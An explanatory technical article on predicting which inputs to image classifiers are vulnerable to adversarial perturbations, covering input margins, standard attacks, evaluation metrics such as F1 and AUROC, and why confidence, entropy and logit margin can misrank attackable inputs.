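# How well uncertainty scores and trained classifiers predict which inputs an adversary can flip

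## What is being predicted and how a prediction is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the possible objects in a photograph or topics of a text. It is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples. For each input, the network computes a raw score for every class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model's confidence is the probability of the predicted class.

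Researchers have known since 2013 that an adversary can often change a model's prediction by altering the input so slightly that a person sees no difference. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) points out that the same attack changes the prediction easily for some images but not for others. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) reviews the work on single inputs and concludes that this difference depends partly on the inputs themselves, not only on the attack or the size of the change it allows.

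The obvious way to find out whether an adversary can flip an input is to attack it, but this is slow. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations, and one of the strongest needed 775 forward and 755 backward passes through the network for each small image. An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass. Researchers therefore try to predict the outcome of an attack without running it. One approach uses an uncertainty proxy, a score such as confidence that comes from the model's ordinary output on the unaltered input. The other trains a vulnerability classifier, a second model that learns from inputs whose resistance to attack has already been measured. Both approaches are meant to find the inputs that an adversary can easily flip on a particular model, called the target model.

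Several groups can use such predictions. The operator of a deployed system could double-check a fragile decision before acting on it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) propose this real-time use in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They also propose using the predictions to select inputs for formal verification, the mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size alters the model's output. Verification takes a lot of computation, so it is best reserved for doubtful cases. *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a verification method for images, lists medical imaging, autonomous driving and security screening among the critical settings for verification. People who train models can use the predictions to choose which examples a human should label, or which to attack during adversarial training, where the model trains on attacked inputs to learn to resist them. Attackers can also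 use the predictions to choose which inputs to target.

### Small changes and how to measure them

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy raised or lowered every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007. On the scale used inside GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, that is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon.

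The size of a change depends on the distance used to measure it. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the panda's alteration has size 0.007 however many pixels it touches. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One change can be larger than another in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Shifting one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both, which is smaller than the first change in ℓ2 but about sixteen times larger in ℓ∞. *FocusBranch* uses another distance, the number of altered pixels. The attack budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make, so it is only meaningful for a specified distance.

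Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why such small shifts matter, starting with the simplest case, a model that computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have average size m, an adversary who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. This effect grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. For the small image above, a shift of 8/255 in every input moves the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

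### The input margin, and inputs that count as attackable or robust

The quantity to predict is the input margin, the size of the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. Write ŷ(x) for the class that the model predicts on input x, and δ for the change. In the form that Ngnawé and colleagues use, the input margin is

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) },

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the chosen distance and "inf" is, for practical purposes, the minimum. Geometrically it is the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class switches. It belongs to an input and a model together: the same photograph can sit near the boundary of one network and far from that of another, which is why some authors single out universally attackable inputs, those that are attackable for every model in a stated set.

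*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) measures the change needed to make some other class score at least as high as the *true* class, so an input that the model already gets wrong has a margin of zero. Under the definition above, the same input can have a large margin if small changes don't alter the model's wrong answer. The least accurate network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, gets 46% of the test images wrong, so for that network the choice of definition affects the margins of nearly half the images.

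Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, use two thresholds to sort inputs by margin. An input is attackable if its margin is below the lower threshold and robust if its margin is above the higher one. They set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39 in ℓ∞ distance for margins measured with a simple attack, and at 0.03 and 0.10 for a stronger attack, which finds smaller changes. They leave a gap between the thresholds because distance only approximates what people notice, and no single number separates visible from invisible changes. Inputs in the gap are neither attackable nor robust, but they stay in the data. Finding the attackable inputs and finding the robust ones are separate yes-or-no tasks, and an image with a margin of 0.2 under the simple attack is a "no" in both.

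Ngnawé and colleagues use one threshold for both categories, most often 8/255, or about 0.031. An image with a measured margin of 0.04 is therefore robust in their study but attackable under the other study's first pair of thresholds, which matters when comparing results from the two.

### Where the labels come from

Training or testing a predictor requires inputs with known margins, but nobody can compute exact margins for deep networks in reasonable time. Finding the smallest change that flips an input is NP-hard, so in practice exact methods become impractical as networks grow.

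For very small networks, the smallest change that flips an input can sometimes be computed exactly, which gives some idea of how far off the approximations are. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested a handwritten-digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they used a strong attack to find a small change that produced that digit. A verification program then searched for a smaller one. At any given size, the program either proves that no such change exists or returns an example, so repeatedly halving the interval closes in on the true minimum. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. In those, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's change, but they saw many cases where it was 30 or 40% smaller. These larger gaps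 are a concern even though the average is reassuring, because each label depends on an individual case.

Verification tools have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in the annual contest, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. But Ngnawé and colleagues still described scaling verification to large image networks as a challenge in 2024, and studies of attackability take their labels from attacks. Verification gives a lower bound on the smallest successful change, while an attack gives an upper bound with no proof that it is tight (*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.02 proves that the margin is at most 0.02, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the input is robust. The reliability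 of a "robust" label therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to assign it.

Four attacks recur in this literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda example, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x)). For logistic regression, this is the most damaging change that moves no pixel by more than ε, but for a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x.

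Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a short FGSM-like step, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points within the budget. They found that runs from 100,000 random points around an image ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

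FGSM and PGD each try to find a successful change within a fixed ε, so getting an input margin from them requires searching for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. Cinà and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and scored the results on a scale where 100 means always matching the smallest change found by any of the tested attacks. Under ℓ∞, FGSM scored 62.9 and an improved PGD scored 97.5, and no attack reached 100.

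The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches directly for the smallest change that flips the prediction. At each step it approximates the decision boundary near the current point as flat, and projects both the current point and the original input onto that approximation. The next point is a weighted mixture of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. Once the prediction has changed, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and resumes. Because FAB returns a distance, one run per input is enough for every threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues used it for that reason to label all 10,000 test images of each dataset.

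AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks and the usual check on the others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function, whose gradient can vanish when the model is very confident. They combined two repaired versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. They tested the ensemble on more than 50 published models with claimed defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack also works at one fixed budget. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had FAB margins above 8/255 with the share that survived AutoAttack at that budget. The two shares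 differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This doesn't prove that the two methods agree on each image, but it makes large errors near that threshold unlikely.

### Related tasks with different targets

Three other detection problems look similar, and researchers often use the same scores for them, especially confidence. Adversarial detection is the task of finding inputs that someone has already altered. Misclassification detection is the task of finding inputs that the model gets wrong. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of finding inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

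The original panda photograph is unaltered, correctly classified and typical of its kind, so a good detector for any of those three problems should let it pass. A good predictor of attackable inputs should still flag it, because a change of 0.007 is enough to flip the network's classification. Adversarial detection should catch the altered copy, which the network classifies as a "gibbon". Attackability also doesn't reveal whether the model is right, because an input close to the decision boundary can lie on either side of it, as Ngnawé and colleagues note.

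Some recent work also uses unaltered inputs but predicts something other than the margin. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* estimates how much optimisation effort an attack will need to make an object detector miss a person. Liang and colleagues test whether attacks, often prepared on a different model, succeed more often on the images their measure ranks as most attackable than on randomly selected images. Effort, transfer between models and margin are probably related, but a predictor that does well on one may not do well on the others.

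### Scoring a predictor

A predictor gives each input a score, and a threshold on the score turns it into a flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are attackable, and a predictor flags 80, of which 60 really are attackable. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attackable, here 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of attackable inputs that the predictor flagged, 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of counts, with TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

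F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

which here gives 120/(120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67.

Whether 0.67 is good depends on how common attackable inputs are. Consider the flag-everything baseline, which calls every input attackable. Let p be the share of attackable inputs among N. Then TP = pN, FP = (1 − p)N and FN = 0, and

F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p).

With p = 0.1, as in the example, the baseline scores 0.18, so the predictor's 0.67 is a large improvement. With p = 0.5, the baseline scores 0.67, and a predictor with that F1 may have learned nothing. Flagging everything is the right baseline, rather than random guessing, because it maximises the expected F1 of a predictor with no information, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Flagging a random half at p = 0.5 would score only 0.50.

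The share p varies widely in practice. The adversarially trained networks of Ngnawé and colleagues still classify between 19% and 68% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255. The attackable share is therefore at most 81% for the weakest network and 32% for the strongest, so the baseline is at most 0.90 and 0.49 respectively. For a standard-trained network, one without adversarial training, almost every image is attackable at such a budget, so the baseline approaches 1 and a predictor can barely improve on it.

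Raina and Gales warn that the scale of F1 shifts with prevalence between their settings, and their results show this. They try every threshold and report the best F1, which can never fall below the flag-everything baseline because the lowest threshold flags every input. On CIFAR-100, with FGSM margins, their three predictors score 0.845, 0.851 and 0.874 at finding all images attackable for the target model. All three score 0.018 when only images that are attackable for the target model and for none of three other networks count. Flagging everything would also score 0.018 if 0.9% of the images were of this kind, so the tie most likely means that none of the three predictors could find these images at all.

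A higher F1 can come with a smaller gain over the baseline. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that catches 68 of 100 positive cases in each of two groups and has the same false alarm rate in both. Its F1 is 0.791 in the group where half the cases are positive and 0.557 in the group where 5% are. The baselines are 0.667 and 0.095, so the gain is much larger in the second group, although the classifier and threshold are the same.

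The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attackable input gets a higher vulnerability score than a randomly chosen input that is not attackable. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1, whatever the value of p. AUROC does depend on the choice of negatives. Discarding borderline inputs makes the task easier, so studies that do this will tend to report a higher AUROC for the same predictor than studies that keep them. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on p. Ngnawé and colleagues give 0.5 as the random level for both areas, but the random level for the precision-recall curve is p, so their precision-recall values above 0.95 on networks with mostly attackable images are less remarkable than they look.

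AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. When missing an attackable input has serious consequences, the false positive rate at 95% recall is more informative. This is the share of other inputs that the predictor flags when its threshold is lowered enough to catch 95% of attackable ones. For one network in the study by Ngnawé and colleagues, the logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits, had an AUROC of 0.83, but catching 95% of the attackable images meant flagging 83% of the robust ones too.

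Rank correlation measures how closely two quantities agree on the order of the inputs, without sorting them into categories. Kendall's version is the share of input pairs that the two quantities order the same way minus the share they order differently. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs out of four. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, and both can compare a predictor with the measured margins or one attack's margins with another's. Raina and Gales used Spearman's to compare FGSM and PGD margins and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 across three networks and two datasets. FGSM, which takes less computation, therefore orders images much as the stronger PGD does, even though the changes it finds are larger. However, both attacks give only upper bounds on the true margins, and because they follow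 the same gradients, they can miss the same small change.

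## Confidence and entropy, and why they can miss an attackable input

The predictors of attackability that need the least computation use only the scores that the target model produces on the unaltered input. The top two classes have equal scores on the decision boundary, so confidence should be low for inputs near the boundary and higher for those farther away. This assumes that the scores change at a similar rate around every input, which may not be true in a deep network.

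### Three scores from the same output

Suppose that a model with K classes gives an input the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into the probabilities

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The confidence is the largest of these, c = max_k p_k. The predictive entropy is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when every class has the same share. The logit margin is

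γ = z_ŷ − max_{j≠ŷ} z_j,

where ŷ is the predicted class. The top two probabilities have the same denominator, so the logit margin is also the logarithm of their ratio. Some work, such as *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), starts from the logit of the true class instead, which makes the logit margin negative when the model is wrong. A deployed system doesn't know the true class, so an uncertainty proxy has to start from the predicted one.

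With two classes, the three scores carry the same information. Confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), and entropy falls steadily as confidence rises, so all three put inputs in the same order. With three classes they can disagree:

| Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

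An input with probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has its top two classes almost tied, and its logit margin is about 14 times smaller than that of an input with (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Yet the model is more certain about the first input by both confidence and entropy. The two scores can also rank inputs differently. An input with (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has higher confidence than the one with (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) but also higher entropy, because entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all the classes, including the unlikely ones.

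Confidence limits the logit margin between the top two classes to a range. If a model with K classes has confidence c above one half, the runner-up's probability lies between (1 − c)/(K − 1) and 1 − c, so the logit margin lies between log(c/(1 − c)) and log(c/(1 − c)) + log(K − 1). This range widens as the number of classes grows, which makes confidence a less precise guide to the margin. At a confidence of 0.9, the range is 2.2 to 4.4 with ten classes and 2.2 to 9.1 with a thousand.

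Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes no predictions, so the decision boundary and all input margins stay the same. The logit margins are all multiplied by that number and keep their order, but the order of the confidences can change. For example, suppose two inputs have class probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Tripling their logits changes their confidences from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.515 and 0.542, which reverses the order. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, write that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, leaves the ranking by confidence unchanged, but this is true for two classes and not in general.

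Large logits also cause a purely numerical problem. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out that with limited decimal precision, the softmax function maps many different outputs to a confidence of exactly one. In single-precision arithmetic, this happens to a two-class model once the logit margin passes about 17. Logit margins of 20 and 60 therefore give the same confidence, although the logits still differ.

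These are reasons to prefer the logit margin to confidence and entropy, but all three scores share a weakness.

### What the scores leave out

A short calculation shows what else the input margin depends on. Write g_j(x) = z_ŷ(x) − z_j(x) for the lead of the predicted class over class j. The prediction flips when one of these leads falls to zero. For a small change δ, the lead is approximately

g_j(x + δ) ≈ g_j(x) + ∇g_j(x)·δ,

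where the gradient ∇g_j(x) lists how fast the lead changes with each pixel value. The adversary wants to reduce the lead as much as possible with a change of a given size. The largest reduction per unit of size is the dual norm of the gradient, written ‖∇g_j(x)‖_*. Under the ℓ∞ distance it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives, for the same reason that small shifts add up in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under the ℓ2 distance the dual norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. The lead reaches zero when the reduction equals it, so the estimated input margin is

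d(x) ≈ min_{j≠ŷ} g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖_*.

The estimated distance at which the runner-up overtakes the predicted class is the logit margin between them divided by the dual norm of that margin's gradient. The runner-up is usually the class that wins. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) found that it was the first to catch up in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255. But another class can be closer. If the runner-up trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 50, and a third class trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 300, the estimated distances are 0.04 for the runner-up and 0.01 for the third class.

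The denominator is the local sensitivity of the model, and none of the three proxies contains it. Consider two images and a two-class model, with an attack budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, in ℓ∞ distance:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 2 |
| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Entropy | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| ℓ1 norm of the gradient | 400 | 50 |
| Estimated input margin | 0.01 | 0.04 |
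| Attackable at 8/255 | yes | no |

All three proxies rank image A as safer. But within the budget, an adversary can take up to 12.5 off A's lead of 4 and only about 1.6 off B's lead of 2. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore miss A and falsely flag B. The gradient norms in the example aren't extreme. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, an ℓ1 norm of 400 means the lead changes by an average of 0.13 per unit of change in one pixel value, where one unit is the full range from black to white.

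How often such reversals happen depends on how much sensitivity varies. Write s(x) for the dual norm of the gradient of the logit margin. Taking logarithms gives

log d(x) ≈ log γ(x) − log s(x).

The logit margin γ almost alone determines how inputs rank by distance to the decision boundary if log s, the log of the sensitivity, varies much less between inputs than log γ does. If the two vary by similar amounts, the proxy will put many pairs of inputs in the wrong order. The proxy does worst when large margins come with large sensitivities, as they would if the network produced larger logits in some regions of the input space than in others. The larger logits would raise γ and s by about the same factor, so the prediction would look safer even though the distance to the boundary was unchanged.

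The omission does no harm in two situations. The first is a linear model with two classes, where the lead is w·x + b and its gradient is the same vector w everywhere. The input margin is then exactly the logit margin divided by ‖w‖_*, and because there are only two classes, confidence and entropy also rank inputs correctly. The second is a model that is equally sensitive around every input and towards every rival class. To first order, its logit margin ranks inputs correctly, a property that Ngnawé and colleagues call margin consistency. With three or more classes, however, its confidence and entropy can still rank inputs wrongly, as in the (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) example.

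The proxies are appealing partly because the last layer of a deep network is linear. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the earlier layers produce from the input. Ngnawé and colleagues explain that the distance from a feature vector to the boundary between classes i and j is exactly the difference in logits divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖_*, where w_i and w_j are the two classes' weights. If these norms are the same for all pairs of classes, the logit margin is proportional to the distance from the boundary in feature space. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) contains a related proof that a model has low confidence only near its decision boundaries. The proof treats the boundary between two classes as a flat surface set by the last layer's weights, so it too concerns distances in feature space. But an adversary changes pixels,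 and a small change in pixels may cause a large change in features for one image and very little change for another.

### A guaranteed distance that can still give the wrong order

Like FGSM, the first-order estimate relies on the gradient at a single point. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned it into a guarantee by replacing the gradient at the input with the steepest gradient nearby. For a model with continuous derivatives,

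d(x) ≥ max_{R>0} min { R, min_{j≠ŷ} g_j(x) / max_{‖y−x‖≤R} ‖∇g_j(y)‖_* }.

The proof sums the slopes of the lead along the straight line from x to the altered input. This sum is the total change in the lead, and no slope exceeds the steepest one within distance R. The adversary must therefore move the input at least g_j(x) divided by that steepest slope to remove a lead of g_j(x). The bound can't exceed R because the calculation includes only gradients within that distance, and taking the outer maximum over R gives the best guarantee. For a linear classifier, the bound equals the input margin.

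The steepest slope within R is a local Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. A global constant has to hold over the whole input space, so the sharp transitions between classes determine it, even for an image in a flat region far from them. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments with kernel methods and one-hidden-layer networks, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

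A global constant is much easier to compute for large networks, since multiplying bounds for the separate layers is enough. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that under the ℓ2 distance

d(x) ≥ γ(x) / (√2·L),

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of logits. The √2 appears because the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by equal amounts. If each moves by a, the logit vector has moved by √2·a and the gap has closed by 2a.

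By this inequality, a larger logit margin guarantees a larger safe distance, but this does not make the logit margin a reliable proxy for the input margin. L is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by guaranteed distance gives the same order as ranking them by logit margin. Images A and B show how the guarantee can hold while the order is wrong. Suppose that the gradient of the lead never has an ℓ1 norm above 400. The guaranteed distances are then 4/400 = 0.01 for A and 2/400 = 0.005 for B. If the true input margins are 0.01 and 0.04, both guarantees are correct, but A has the larger guarantee and the smaller input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues argue more generally that a Lipschitz constant sets an upper bound on each input's logit margin, and that an input far from the boundary can have a logit margin well below its bound.

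This matters more the looser the bound is. If every input margin lay between its guaranteed distance and k times that distance, the logit margin would correctly order any two inputs whose logit margins differed by more than a factor of k. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the looseness of a variant of their bound on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The computed Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, and the global constant was 1.13 times the local one. The changes found by DeepFool, an attack that repeats the first-order step until the prediction flips, were 1.82 times as large as the local bound. The median guaranteed distance was 0.012, and the median change that DeepFool found was 0.97. These differ by a factor of about 80, so the guarantee determines the order of very few pairs.

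Most of that factor comes from the crude calculation of L rather than the network's behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the ranking by logit margin is bad. The factor of 1.82 is more informative because it remains even when each image gets its own constant. Training the same network to have large logit margins relative to L shrank the median gap between guarantee and attack to 1.72, and the logit margin should be a much better guide for such a network. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) starts from a similar theorem, in which the guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the logit margin to a local Lipschitz constant. Its training method also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under random perturbations, which reduces average sensitivity, but an adversary picks the worst direction.

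Kalita and Singh prove, without using Lipschitz constants, that a change can flip a prediction only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the distance the change moves the logits. They then apply mild alterations, such as blur and small rotations, to a set of unlabelled images and record how far the logits move. A new image gets a certificate if its logit margin exceeds a high quantile of √2 times those distances. The probability that an image has a certificate and still flips stays below a chosen limit, which held in all 84 runs. The method replaces each image's own sensitivity with one figure for the whole set, which works because the alterations don't depend on the model. An adversary searches for the change that moves the logits most harmfully, so a quantile measured on blurred and rotated images doesn't protect against attacks.

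### Evidence that the scores work anyway

The proxies fail in practice only if sensitivity varies enough between inputs, and it may not. Cubuk and colleagues argued that logit differences alone explain most of what happens under small attacks. They attributed adversarial examples to what they called an inherent uncertainty in neural networks' predictions, meaning that the top two logits are nearly equal for many inputs.

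They start with a first-order estimate like the one above, except that the adversary follows the gradient of the loss. The two estimates are equal when there are two classes and distance is measured in ℓ2. They compared the estimate with the smallest budget that fooled the network on every test image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found the two were close where that budget was small. They then replaced each image's sensitivity with the dataset average. This reduces the estimate to the logit margin times a constant, so comparing it with the measured budgets directly tests the margin as a proxy. They report that the two were still strongly correlated, but they show only a plot and give no coefficient.

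Their remaining evidence is how the share of inputs that an attack flips grows with the attack's budget ε. If logits behave like independent random draws, the chance that the top two differ by less than a small amount t is roughly proportional to t, so the share of flipped inputs should grow in proportion to ε. Across networks for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the share flipped by FGSM and PGD grew as a power of ε with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3, which is roughly proportional. The pattern held even for a network trained on digits with randomly shuffled labels.

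That regularity is weaker support for the proxies than it appears, because it concerns how many inputs flip, not which ones. Suppose sensitivity s varies widely and is independent of the logit margin γ. An input flips when γ/s is at most ε, or equivalently when γ is at most s·ε, so the share of inputs that flip is about C·ε times the average of s. This is still proportional to ε, so the same law would appear even if the logit margin ranked inputs poorly. Only the comparison on individual MNIST images gives evidence about how well the proxies rank inputs.

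The budgets were also very small. On ImageNet the power law held below 0.2/255, a fortieth of the usual 8/255, although the networks still lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy at the top of that range. On CIFAR-10 it held up to 1/255. At larger budgets the share levelled off, and Cubuk and colleagues suspected a different mechanism. A proxy that works at these small budgets may therefore not work at 8/255.

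Another of their experiments shows the difference between raising the logit margin and moving the boundary. They trained networks with a penalty on entropy, which pushed the logits apart. Accuracy under attack improved when the attacker used the network's own gradients, but not significantly when the attacker prepared the changes on another model. If the boundary had moved away from the images, both kinds of attack should have become harder. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a clearer case, in which some training methods produce extremely overconfident models that seem to resist attacks. Their robustness dropped significantly when the logits were divided by a constant fitted on validation data, which changes no prediction. The attacks had been failing because of the scale of the logits. An extreme scale can therefore distort both parts of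 a proxy test, since it inflates the confidence and can also inflate the attack-based margins used as labels.

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared scores image by image on four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They wanted to know how typical each image was of its dataset, and two of their five measures were adversarial distance, the ℓ2 size of the smallest change that a strong attack found, and the mean confidence of an ensemble of N models,

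(1/N) Σ_i max_k p_k^(i)(x),

where p^(i) is the output of model i. All five measures were strongly correlated overall. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with ensemble confidence and with agreement between the models. On the three smaller datasets it had a closer match in a measure called holdout retraining, which fine-tunes the model on other data and records how much its output on the image changes.

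They suggest that the difficulty of the task explains the contrast. On ImageNet, confidence varies enough between images to approximate the distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST, it varies little because models give most images a probability of 0.999 or more, including wrongly labelled ones. Holdout retraining moves the boundary slightly and checks whether the model's prediction for an image changes, which is closer to measuring distance. But it can't replace a quick proxy for new inputs, because the model first has to train on the images it will score.

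In the same study, MNIST images of the digit 1 are a real counterpart of image A, with extremely high average confidence but a low adversarial distance. The models learn the class easily, yet a small change turns a 1 into something else. Because confidence is misleading for the whole class, a confidence threshold that works well on average could pass nearly all of one kind of attackable input.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured ℓ2 input margins for the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using one standard-trained network for each dataset. They sorted the images into ten equal groups by margin. Average confidence rose with the margin on all three datasets, so confidence does carry information about which images are easy to attack. But average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and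 the gap was generally largest among the most easily attacked images, though not in ImageNet's lowest-margin group.

Overconfidence distorts the ranking when it is concentrated on attackable images, rather than constant across all of them, because it raises the scores that should be lowest and narrows the gap to the rest. It also makes a fixed cut-off unsafe, since a rule that accepts every prediction above 0.9 will accept more fragile ones than a reader of the scores would expect. Averages over a tenth of the data hide how widely individual images scatter, so there could still be many images like A despite the rising trend. The trend also holds only for images that the network didn't train on. Qin and colleagues note that confidence on training images is close to 100% almost everywhere, so it sorts them poorly.

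### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Training several models gives a further source of uncertainty, the disagreement between them. Let p̄ be the average of the probabilities from M models. The entropy of p̄ measures total uncertainty, and

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

measures the part that comes from disagreement. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes this difference as the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in an ensemble, meaning uncertainty about which model is right. If two models give a pair of classes the probabilities (0.98, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.98), each is confident, but the average is an even split and the disagreement is 0.60 out of a possible 0.69. If both models give (0.5, 0.5), the disagreement is zero.

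Disagreement between separately trained copies of a network might reveal attackable inputs that confidence misses. Each training run puts the boundary in a slightly different place, so an input close to it may fall on different sides in different runs even when each model's confidence is high. Qin and colleagues trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities varied much more between runs for easily attacked images than for robust ones, on all three datasets. This may partly reflect differences in confidence, since a probability close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found that ensemble agreement and ensemble confidence were the most closely correlated of all their measures, which is a reason to expect only modest gains from using disagreement as well. Neither study tests whether adding disagreement to confidence improves the ranking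 of inputs by margin.

An ensemble can add only limited information, because disagreement describes a collection of models, while the input margin belongs to one target model. All the models could assign an image to the same class with high confidence, even though small changes to the image would sharply change their outputs. This seems to happen with the digit 1.

Bayesian neural networks use a probability distribution over the weights instead of a handful of separately trained models, and average their predictions over it. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) directly attacked the uncertainty of such networks on MNIST digits and on images from another dataset, notMNIST, which should have had higher entropy. Small changes to the images shifted the entropy substantially, and a sufficiently strong attack almost erased the difference in entropy between the two datasets.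 The results show that entropy is still sensitive to small changes after averaging over weights, so low entropy on one image doesn't guarantee low entropy on similar images. The experiment didn't test whether entropy on an unaltered image predicts its input margin.

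## The logit margin in adversarially trained models

The logit margin ranks inputs reliably if the model is about equally sensitive around all of them. Standard training does little to ensure this. Adversarial training might, because it penalises the model when a small change to a training image raises the loss. Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit margins with measured input margins in 32 adversarially trained image classifiers and found that the two agreed well in 30 of them.

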